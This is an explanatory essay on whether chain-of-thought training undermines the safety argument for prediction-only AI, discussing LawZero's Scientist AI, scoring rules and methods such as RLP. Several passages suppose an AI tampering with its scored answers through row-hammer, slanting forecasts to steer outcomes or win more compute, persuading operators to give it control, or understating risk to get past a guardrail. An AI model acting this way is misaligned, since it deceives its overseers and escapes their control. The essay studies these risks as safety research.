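# Does internal reasoning weaken the safety case for AI trained only to predict?

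## What it means to train a system only to predict, and why that is thought safe

A predictor is a system that outputs a probability or a guess about something it has not seen, such as whether it will rain in Montreal on a given day or what the next word of a document is. Weather services have used statistical predictors for decades. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also start out as predictors. Their developers first train them to guess the next word across a vast body of text, then train them to hold conversations and carry out tasks.

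Some AI safety researchers see the later training as a main source of danger. It uses task rewards, which are training signals for completing a task or pleasing a judge, and these favour whatever outputs bring about the rewarded result. A system trained this way may pursue ends that nobody chose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this "implicit agency" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. To address it, they propose Scientist AI, a design whose central component would be trained only to predict accurately.

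In prediction-only training, the developer scores only how well the system's final prediction matches the answer. The argument for safety is that such a system has no reason to acquire goals of its own. This argument is easy to accept for a program that turns a question directly into a number. But today's strong predictors reason at length, look things up, check their drafts and run other programs, all of which involve choosing what to do next. Researchers disagree about whether such choices can produce goals even when only the final prediction is scored.

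### What a reasoning predictor does

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes asking a commercial forecaster built by the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents (separate runs of a model, each with part of the work) and gone through 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A skilled human forecaster Alexander consulted put the chance at 5 to 10%.

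Work of this kind has several parts. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Each passage feeds into the next, so an early choice of approach shapes everything after it. Retrieval means fetching documents during the work, using search terms the model supplies. In self-review, the system examines and revises its own draft prediction or reasoning. Tool use means calling outside programs, such as a calculator or a web browser, and some of those calls leave effects on other machines. A scaffold is the ordinary program code around the model that determines which questions reach the model and what leaves the system.

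AI forecasters of this type now come close to the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus in summer 2026 by 0.26 points per question, a margin not statistically distinguishable from a tie. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on its own benchmark in July.

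These systems are still not pure examples of prediction-only training. Most run on general-purpose models whose developers also used task rewards, so finding a goal in one of them would not by itself show that the reasoning caused it.

### How a prediction earns its score

In training, the system receives a question and outputs a probability. A program compares that probability with the correct answer, computes a penalty, and adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. This repeats, often billions of times.

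The usual penalty for language models is log loss, which equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct next word a probability of 0.5, 4.61 if it gave 0.01, and infinite if it gave zero. Choosing the model with the lowest average log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common method in statistics for fitting a probability distribution to data.

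The Brier score comes from weather forecasting and suits yes-or-no questions. It equals (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) says that Brier, in 1950, was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

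An example shows why his rule has that property. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and her forecast cannot affect the weather. If she reports *p*, her expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)². This is lowest when *p* is 0.7, the probability she believes. The table gives her expected penalty for four possible reports under this rule and under the plain distance between *p* and *y*, a rule that looks reasonable but lacks the property.

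| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (her belief) | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

A forecaster scored by the absolute difference between her stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1) does best by claiming certainty that she does not have. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true belief always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

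The calculation assumes the chance of rain stays at 70% whatever the forecaster reports. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes the set-up as a game in which a player quotes a distribution, Nature reveals a value, and the player receives a penalty. The quote has no influence on what Nature reveals. Without that condition, the guarantee no longer holds. If announcing rain could make it rain, a forecaster who reported 1.0 and so made rain certain would receive no penalty, compared with the honest forecaster's 0.21.

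Another limit, important for safety, is that the penalty depends only on the probabilities a system reports and the correct answer. Two systems that report the same probabilities get the same score, however they computed them.

### Answers on file and events still to come

A report can influence the answer only if somebody records the answer afterwards. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used this idea to distinguish "postdiction", a guess about something that has already happened, from "prediction", a guess about something that has not. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned by postdiction. Its training program hid the next word of a text and compared the model's guess with that word, which a human author had probably written years before.

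Fixed-data scoring checks predictions against answers already on file, which the system's outputs cannot change. Live-outcome scoring checks a prediction against events that happen after it is released and that it may affect. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to predict Brazil's result. He can get a perfect score by predicting defeat and then playing to lose.

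The wording of a question does not determine which kind of scoring applies. A developer can take last year's match, withhold every document written after kick-off, and ask for the probability of a home win. This looks like forecasting to the system, but the result is already recorded. Training on old answers also does not limit a system to predicting the past. Byrnes expected that a model that keeps correcting its picture of the world against recorded data would become good at real forecasts too. LawZero expects the same of its own design, reasoning that efficient prediction requires general regularities and cannot rely on memorised facts.

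Even when the training data is fixed, a system could in theory change the answers it is scored against. Those answers are stored in a computer's memory, and a program can sometimes corrupt memory cells by accessing neighbouring cells very rapidly, a fault called row-hammer. A system that changed the stored answer to match its own guess would earn a perfect score. Byrnes replies that backpropagation, the standard training method, would not reinforce this trick, because it derives each correction from the mathematical formula for the loss, which has no term for damaged memory. Training by trial and error would preserve and refine the trick, because it keeps whatever scored well. The protection is therefore weaker when developers train by trial and error, as they commonly do with chains of thought.

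### What would count as a goal

A goal-directed disposition is a tendency to choose outputs because of what they will bring about in the world. A weather model's storm warning can empty the beaches without the model having this disposition, as long as that effect played no part in producing the warning. In principle, one could test for the disposition by keeping the evidence and the correct answer the same and varying only what would follow from releasing the prediction. If the prediction changes, the system is choosing it partly because of its consequences.

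Under LawZero's looser criterion, a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in any way. This would include a system that adjusts an election forecast because publishing it will shift some votes, even though the system may be doing so only to make the forecast accurate, with no preference about who wins.

Modelling goals is different from having them. To estimate whether a burglar will choose the back door, a predictor has to represent what the burglar wants and how burglars plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that one can model agents scientifically without being an agent, and most parties to the dispute could accept this. Describing a plan is also different from pursuing it. If someone asks which route into the house would most probably succeed, a predictor may output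 something that reads like a burglar's plan, but the aim in it came from the person who asked. If that person then breaks in, the harm is a case of misuse, which calls for other safeguards.

Because nobody can observe an aim directly, Bengio and colleagues propose looking for a sign of one in behaviour, namely that the system reliably produces an outcome it would almost never reach without an aim. By that standard, a single slanted forecast is little evidence of an aim, but a long run of errors that all help to bring about the same result would be much harder to explain by chance.

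### The safety case, step by step

The idea of making AI safe by restricting it to answering questions is older than language models. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They reviewed various methods of controlling such a system and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A sufficiently capable oracle with its own aims could pursue them through its answers, for instance by persuading its operators to give it more control.

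The oracle literature mostly assumed a powerful mind and dealt with how to contain it. The case for prediction-only training is instead about how the system is trained, and is meant to show that dangerous aims would not arise. Critics dispute each of its four steps.

1. The score depends only on accuracy. This is a fact about the training set-up, and a developer can check it. The dispute here is over practice: how developers train a chain of thought, and whether they reward only the prediction at the end of it. A developer who also grades the reasoning for being persuasive, or who starts from a model that task rewards have already shaped, has left prediction-only training behind.

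2. Changing the world cannot raise accuracy on fixed data, because the answers were on file before the system produced any output. People who worry about self-fulfilling forecasts reply that useful forecasters will sooner or later face live-outcome scoring, where the step fails. Retrieval and tool use put pressure on it from another side. A system that can send commands to other machines is able to affect things before it has given its prediction, possibly including the place where the answers are stored.

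3. Training therefore never rewards changing the world. Bengio and colleagues make this a formal requirement, consequence-invariance: training must never favour a predictor because of what releasing its predictions would cause. They apply it to the developer's own choices as well, so that nobody may pick among saved versions of a model by how well their forecasts turned out after release. Critics who regard reasoning as a form of acting accept that the world outside goes unrewarded. They object that training still rewards picking a line of thought for what it will lead to, and that this is practice in steering.

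4. So training selects no disposition to change the world. This is where most of the disagreement lies, since a disposition might appear without any reward for it. A model could take over goals from the human text it learned to predict. An inner optimizer, a search process that arises inside a trained model and has an objective of its own, could form because searching helps with prediction, and its objective need not match the score. Self-review adds the possibility that a system examining its draft will start to weigh what the draft would do once released.

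The fourth step does not follow from the third alone. Even if training never rewards a disposition, it may not penalize it either, because a disposition that does not reduce accuracy on the training data does not worsen the score. The case therefore also has to assume that such dispositions are rare among accurate predictors and that training does not happen to drift towards them. Bengio and colleagues accept that they need to defend this assumption. They argue that serious harm would take many false answers, all consistent with one another, and that training is very unlikely to find such a pattern without a signal pointing towards it.

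## How a chain of thought is trained when only the prediction is scored

Old records hold the answers a predictor should reach, but rarely the thinking that leads to them. A match report gives the result but not how a good forecaster would have reasoned before kick-off. A developer who wants a model to think first has few examples of good thinking to train it on. Paying people to write them is expensive, and grading the model's own thoughts would add a second score, which prediction-only training rules out. The remaining option is to score only the final prediction, which also trains the thoughts because the prediction depends on them.

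### The probability of an answer as a sum over thoughts

Let *x* be the context, *c* a thought and *y* the correct answer. The model writes *c* with probability *p*(*c* | *x*) and, having written it, gives the correct answer a probability of *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*). It could have written many other thoughts, so its overall probability for the answer is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

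*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), summed over every possible *c*

Suppose a model forecasting a football match thinks about injuries half the time and about the weather the other half. It gives the correct result a probability of 0.8 after thinking about injuries and 0.2 after thinking about the weather, so its overall probability is 0.5. If it thought about injuries every time, that would rise to 0.8. The model can improve by changing what it thinks about, without learning anything new about football.

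Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, used this formula to train language models on maths and logic problems. The thought is a latent variable, meaning that it affects the data without appearing in it. Ideally, the model would train on the thoughts that are most probable given the correct answer. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes how to train a model to produce such thoughts. LawZero's design includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes explanations.

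No computer can add up all the terms of the sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible thoughts of 100 tokens. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, replace the sum with something a program can estimate from a few samples. They rely on Jensen's inequality, by which the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

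average of ln *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) over the model's thoughts ≤ ln *p*(*y* | *x*)

In the football example, the left side is about −0.92 and the right side is ln 0.5, about −0.69. The right side can never be lower than the left, so raising the left side raises the lowest value the right side can take. The two sides are equal when every thought the model might write leads to the same probability. Tang and colleagues also narrow the gap by averaging the probabilities from several thoughts before taking the logarithm.

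The left side, with its sign reversed, is the expected log loss of a system that thinks once and then reports a probability. Raising the lower bound therefore means reducing the log loss of the prediction the system actually gives.

### What the gradient rewards

To raise the bound, a program needs its gradient, which shows how the bound would change if each weight changed slightly. The weights affect the bound by determining which thoughts the model writes and what it predicts after each one. The gradient, written ∇, therefore has a thought term and a prediction term, both averaged over the thoughts the model samples:

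ln *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) · ∇ ln *p*(*c* | *x*)  [thought term]  +  ∇ ln *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)  [prediction term]

The prediction term is ordinary next-word training with the thought added to the context. The thought term comes from the identity ∇*p* = *p* · ∇ ln *p*, which turns a sum over all possible thoughts into an average over those the model writes. The first factor in the thought term is a score, the log-probability of the correct answer after the thought. The second factor is the direction that makes the thought more probable, and the score sets how far to move. This is a standard formula in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

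Log-probabilities are never positive, so programs usually subtract the average score for the same question. In the football example, thinking about injuries scores 0.69 above the average and thinking about the weather 0.69 below it, so the model will think about injuries more often. Nobody told the model that injuries matter more, and the formula has no term for whether a thought is true or well argued. Right-or-wrong rewards likewise reinforce any reasoning that yields a correct answer, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

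### Reinforcement Pre-Training: a reward for the right guess

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, Microsoft Research, June 2025) tests a simple version of this idea. A program cuts off a passage and prompts the model to reason about what comes next. The model writes eight responses, each with a thought and a guess. A guess scores 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. The program then makes responses that score above the average of the eight more probable and the others less probable. In one sample, the text breaks off after "we can go over some", and the model's thought lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible continuations.

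The training text came from OmniMATH, which has 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Dong and colleagues used a small model to screen out the many tokens that are easy to guess without reasoning. They then trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion weights, for 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of tokens guessed correctly on 200 samples held back from training.

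| Model | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no thought | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, thought first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After training, thought first | **45.1** | **33.6** | **23.8** |

Before training, the model's predictions were much worse when it reasoned first, probably in part because it tried to solve the problem instead of continuing the text. After training, the model predicted better with reasoning than the starting model did without it, although the reward had depended only on the predictions.

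The starting model had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained with task rewards, so this was not a clean case of prediction-only training. The reward also differs from a proper scoring rule because it pushes the model towards the single most likely guess. If "steps" comes next 60% of the time and "examples" 40%, a model that guesses in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always guesses "steps" is right 60% of the time. The frequency of the model's guesses is therefore no longer a guide to how uncertain it should be.

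Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how right-or-wrong rewards relate to log loss. If *p* is the model's chance of reaching the right answer, a right-or-wrong reward trains it to raise *p*, and log loss trains it to raise ln *p*. The logarithm expands into a series:

ln *p* = −(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)²/2 − (1 − *p*)³/3 − …

The right-or-wrong reward corresponds to the first term alone. Log loss gives more weight to hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly one time in a hundred, the gradient from that question is 100 times as large under log loss as under the right-or-wrong reward. The method Tajwar and colleagues propose comes closer to log loss as the program samples more thoughts per question.

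*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extended this result. It describes ordinary text training, training on demonstrations and suitable forms of reinforcement learning as one likelihood-fitting procedure applied to different data. The same algebra applies when the "right answer" is a computer program that passes its tests, which is a task reward. The safety case therefore depends on what determines the score, and a training method's safety cannot be judged by whether its developers call it reinforcement learning or likelihood fitting.

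### RLP: a reward for the gain in probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, developed a method at NVIDIA that rewards a thought for how much it raises the log-probability of the next token. It works as follows:

1. The program picks a token in a document and shows the model everything before it.
2. The model writes several thoughts. The team settled on 16, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
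3. For each thought, the program computes the log-probability that the model, with the thought in view, gives to the real next token.
4. The program computes the log-probability for the same token from a baseline, a slowly updated copy of the model that sees no thought.
5. The difference between the two is the thought's reward.
6. The program makes thoughts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

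Suppose the baseline gives the right token a probability of 0.2, and the model writes three thoughts.

| Thought | Probability of the right token | Reward | Adjusted for the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 | −1.39 |

The last column shows each reward's difference from the group's average of 0.23, multiplied by 3/2 to correct for each thought counting towards its own average. Thought B does no harm, but it becomes less common because its reward is below the group's average. The baseline is the same for all three thoughts, so it cancels out of the last column. The weights change according to how much each thought helps compared with the other two, as in the thought term of Tang and colleagues' gradient.

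RLP leaves out the prediction term and directly trains only the thought tokens. The same network also makes the predictions, so they may change too. Averaged over the data, a thought's reward equals how much it reduces log loss relative to the baseline.

Unlike Dong and colleagues, the NVIDIA team started from models that had not yet had the usual training for conversation and tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLP raised the average score on a set of maths and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, using a billion tokens of general training text. Ordinary next-token training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. Writing thoughts takes extra computation, so the team also compared RLP with ordinary training that used the same computation and 35 times as much text. RLP still scored higher, at 43.4% compared with 38.0%. It also scored higher than Reinforcement Pre-Training at equal computation, at 42.9%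 compared with 35.7%.

Allowing longer thoughts raised the average score from 11.5% with a limit of 64 tokens to 42.2% with a limit of 2,048.

### Successors in 2026

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared right-or-wrong rewards with log-probability rewards by training two small models on maths problems with each kind. On the MATH benchmark, the Llama model solved about 43% of the problems with either reward when it gave its most probable answer.

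However, its perplexity was 13.9 with the right-or-wrong reward and 2.2 with the log-probability reward. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so lower is better. A right-or-wrong reward barely distinguishes giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 from giving it zero, while log loss penalises zero far more. A safety case that relies on honest probabilities therefore depends on which reward trains the thoughts, even where accuracy is the same.

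On long answers such as mathematical proofs, the log-probability reward nearly eliminated the thoughts. The Llama model's average thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and its predictions were no better than those of a model trained without thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, early on, the correct answer tended to get a lower probability after longer thoughts. When they forced the model to keep its thoughts long, it performed worse. Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long and eventually got thoughts that helped with proofs.

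The collapse is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that training removes thoughts that make predictions worse. But it gives no reason to expect training to remove thoughts, or parts of thoughts, that don't affect the score.

Other developers have moved away from scoring the prediction itself. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had models at Tencent predict whole sentences. A predicted sentence rarely matches the real one word for word, so a second language model judges whether the two mean the same thing.

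In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) use a strong model to rewrite the original text and to judge the trained model's continuations for quality, safety and factuality. They say they do not always want the continuations to match the original. The judgment serves as a task reward, so a thought can earn it by leading to text the judge prefers. Developers who train models to forecast events can do without a judge, because the outcome shows whether a forecast was right.

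### What trial and error keeps

The protection Byrnes described against tampering with the stored answer applies only to learning by backpropagation, which computes corrections from the formula for the loss, not from the number the computer records. If a model trained this way happened to find a method of improving the recorded number, training would be as likely to remove that behavior as to keep it.

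Sampled thoughts don't have this protection. Backpropagation still handles the prediction term, but the thought term uses the log-probability as a plain number, which RLP's program explicitly treats as a constant. If a thought caused the computer to record a better number by a route nobody intended, training would make that thought more common, even though the data is fixed and the developer scores only the prediction.

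How much the loss matters depends on what a thought can affect. In Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP, a thought is only text that the same network reads back. The computer carries out much the same operations whatever the text says, so a thought that corrupted the computer's memory would be extraordinarily unlikely to arise. Training cannot reinforce a thought that never occurs. Flaws in the scoring program are a more realistic danger. If Reinforcement Pre-Training had not required each guess to end at a token boundary, a model could have earned rewards by guessing single letters. A model has many more unintended ways to score well when its thoughts can include commands to other programs, even if prediction loss alone trains those commands.

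The side effects observed in the thoughts themselves are mostly changes in length and style. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show how one such change arises. They trained small networks to multiply 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed a step-by-step running product before the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. After ordinary next-token training, the networks wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time they gave only an answer, which was no more accurate than chance.

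Tsilivis and colleagues then rewarded only the final answer. Under most of the training methods they tried, accuracy soon rose from chance to 100%, and the typical response grew from 1 step to 50. Long responses became more common because they were more often correct, even though length itself was not rewarded. In a simplified calculation, 25 long responses and about 37 short ones out of every 100 are correct. If the next round of training imitates only the correct responses, 40% of the responses it imitates are long. That share rises to 57% and then 73% in the following rounds.

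Larger models show related effects. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that rewarding correct final answers also shifted a model towards the style of its "thinking" mode. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly changed the first two tokens of a response, and giving the original model the same opening recovered most of the accuracy gain. In these cases, reinforcement learning seems to have mostly selected among habits the model already had.

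Credit is also imprecise within a thought, because RLP applies the same adjusted reward to every token. In a thought that improves the prediction, an irrelevant remark is reinforced as much as the sentence that helped. If the remark appears equally often in good and bad thoughts, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out over many samples. If it tends to appear in good thoughts, it becomes more common even though it doesn't improve the prediction.

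None of this amounts to a goal about the world. A model that has learned to consider injuries first does so because such thoughts led to better predictions. With fixed data and no tools, a thought is meant to affect only the text that follows it, up to and including the prediction. Even a thought that corrupted the stored answer might be just a habit, a string of text that became common because it had once worked. If the developer moved the answer, the habit would fail, whereas a system that aimed to change the answer would look for another way to reach it.

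A model might still come to aim at a good recorded score, and not just at an accurate prediction. As long as tampering never succeeds in training, both aims would lead to the same outputs. The outputs would differ only once the model could access the answers. The experiments with Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP do not settle whether such an aim develops, because they measured how well the models predicted text and answered test questions.

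## The view that the training signal keeps a reasoning predictor safe

Training on fixed data could still leave a system with an aim that nobody rewarded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, gives the most developed argument that this is unlikely to end in serious harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that the coordinated false answers needed for serious harm are very rare among equally accurate predictors, and that nothing in training leads towards them. They don't claim that a harmful aim could never form.

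LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a system that "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. The paper's claim that the system "is given no stake" is weaker, because it describes the training and leaves open whether the trained system has a stake. Most of the paper's technical work is aimed at showing that this training produces a system without one.

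### What the Predictor learns to approximate

Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model, by contrast, predicts how a text continues, and a very likely continuation can be false. LawZero therefore labels its training text by who said what, so that the Predictor can treat a claim as evidence without taking it as true.

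The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which gives every hypothesis a probability before any data arrive, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the data best. Suppose two explanations for a hospital's falling infection rate each have a prior probability of 0.5. If the first gave the observed record a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.1, their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. A forecast for next year then averages the two explanations' predictions, weighted by these posterior probabilities. In Scientist AI, the hypotheses are causal models, which are programs describing what causes what, and the prior favours shorter ones.

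Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if the prior, the data and the class of models alone determine its answers, so that the consequences of those answers have no influence on them. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for instance because the data are scarce. No computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so training only moves the Predictor towards it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, *J*, that equals zero only when every answer matches the posterior, but they do not specify its formula.

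Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design, describe training as a path between two harmless points. Training starts with a randomly initialised network, which is too disorganised to have a coherent goal, and moves toward the posterior, which has no preference about how the world turns out. Every real training run stops somewhere between the two, where the danger lies.

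Scientist AI's developers want to train the Predictor only on labelled data, so they would not start from an existing language model. The argument therefore does not cover current AI forecasters or the models trained with Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP, all of which were first trained on ordinary text. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan across many answers.

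### How the Explainer and the Predictor share the reasoning

The Predictor can answer a question directly or with help from the Explainer, a trained model that proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and how likely the answer is in either case. With *x* for the context, *y* for the statement in question and *z* for the possible truth values of the intermediate statements, the result is an average:

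*Q*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *Q*(*z* | *x*) · *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the values of *z*

Suppose someone asks whether a city will close a bridge this year, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the deck has a crack". The Predictor gives the crack a probability of 0.2. It gives closure a probability of 0.7 if there is a crack and 0.05 if there is none. The overall probability of closure is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.18. With many statements, the system estimates this sum from samples, as in training on chains of thought.

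The steps in this kind of reasoning determine the final probability by arithmetic, whereas an ordinary chain of thought can end in a probability that disagrees with its steps. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect it to make hidden steering harder. For example, to report a closure risk of 0.02, a Predictor would have to falsify more than one number. Giving the crack a probability of zero would lower the risk only to 0.05, so the Predictor would also have to understate the risk for a sound bridge. Both false numbers would then conflict with its statements about inspection reports, traffic loads and repair budgets, and *J* penalises such inconsistencies. A person can also read the intermediate statements, which are in plain language, and question the Predictor about each one.

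Fornasiere and colleagues go further and say that the part that generates ideas need not be trustworthy if a neutral estimator checks its output. They compare this with proof systems in computer science, in which a simple, reliable checker uses arguments from a powerful but untrusted prover.

The comparison holds only in part. For a proof system, mathematicians show that the checker has only a small probability of accepting a false claim, whatever argument it is given. Nobody has shown this for the Predictor. If the Predictor were perfectly consistent, the average would be the same whatever statements the Explainer proposed, by the law of total probability, so the Explainer could do no harm but would also be useless. The Explainer helps because a real Predictor is inconsistent. Asked directly, the Predictor might give the bridge closure a probability of only 0.06, and thinking about cracks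 corrects the mistake. An Explainer that brought up last year's repainting instead could leave the mistake in place, even if every statement in its explanation was true.

How developers would train the Explainer therefore matters, but Bengio and colleagues say little about this and give no training objective. They describe the Explainer as a learned model that samples relevant statements, and compare its output to a chain of thought. They also require that when a person in the data asserts a claim, the Explainer include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations.

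In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the predictor "is not trained by reinforcement learning". This may be true of the network that assigns probabilities, but the most obvious way to train an Explainer is to sample proposals and make the helpful ones more likely. That would be reinforcement learning, as is the thought term in the gradient for chains of thought. Bengio and colleagues use one symbol, *Q*, for the Predictor with or without the Explainer, so their safety theorem covers both. A developer relying on the theorem would have to show that the Explainer's training meets its conditions too.

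### Training without regard to consequences

The main condition is consequence-invariance, which informally means that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers.

The ban on realised consequences excludes live-outcome scoring. The ban on predicted consequences also prevents training from simulating how people would react to a forecast and rewarding forecasts that get a good reaction. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the design, Bengio (2025) gave a reason for this second ban. A system that learned to reduce its expected future errors could slant its predictions so that engineers gave it more computing power. The ban on desired consequences includes good ones. A developer may not reward forecasts for making people safer, because that would also teach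 the Predictor to choose answers for their effects.

The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the training objective into two parts. Under the first, the Predictor learns explanations from past data, and under the second, it extends them to questions about the future. A standard programming device, the stop-gradient, prevents errors on the second part from changing the explanations. Without it, training might preserve an explanation of the past because it led to convenient forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have not yet checked whether this construction satisfies their formal definition.

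The formal definition uses symmetry. Take all the ways the world might go, and swap them around so that each one changes places with another that has the same past and the same prior probability. For a future coin toss, for example, the swap could exchange heads and tails. Call the swap σ, and let σ*Q* be the Predictor that answers every question as *Q* answers the swapped question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

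*J*(σ*Q*) = *J*(*Q*)  and  ν(σ*Q*ₜ | σ*Q*ₜ₋₁) = ν(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁)

where ν is the probability that one training step leads from the second Predictor to the first. A training process that favoured Predictors for making the coin land heads would break the rule, because it would treat the swapped version differently. The Bayesian posterior itself passes the test: the swap leaves both the prior and the recorded data as they were, and the posterior depends on nothing else. So does a useless Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything.

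Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The Predictor's announced probability of "up" becomes the true probability, as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is correct. Accuracy alone would therefore let the Predictor steer the number towards 5, by announcing a high chance of "up" at 3 and a low one at 7. Symmetry rules this out, because mirroring the number line around zero must also mirror the Predictor's behaviour. A Predictor that pushes up at 3 must push down equally hard at −3, which is away from 5, so it can't steer towards 5 from every starting point. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

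This protection requires symmetries that are hard to find for most real harms. A future in which an AI system takes over a data centre has no obvious counterpart with the same past and the same prior probability. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such counterparts exist, and that they have not analysed this. They also leave open exactly how the formal definition relates to the informal one. In practice, a developer would mostly rely on the informal rule, which somebody can at least check by reading the training code.

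The condition applies to the training process, not to the Predictor it produces. A newly initialised network will almost certainly make lopsided errors that violate the symmetry, and a partly trained one may too. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a further argument to show that the trained Predictor is safe.

### The guardrail and what it would take to get past it

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a harm, *H*, that the designers have chosen, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold converts the two probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by a set threshold, α, or more.

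LawZero imagines a user asking whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55% and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by 42, raising the log-odds by 3.7. The scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of the 55% figure.

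The guardrail is designed to be sensitive to consequences, but it follows a written rule that people can inspect. Its weakness is its reliance on the Predictor it is meant to check. If the Predictor had put the risk from the toxin answer at 1%, the guardrail would have let the answer through. A Predictor could therefore cause serious harm through its answers only if it underestimated the risk each time the scaffold queried it.

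Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit, *A*_safe, compared with a system that never answers. They measure the increase over the whole period of use, according to the ideal posterior. This definition excludes deliberate misuse of honest answers and harms that nobody could have foreseen from the data.

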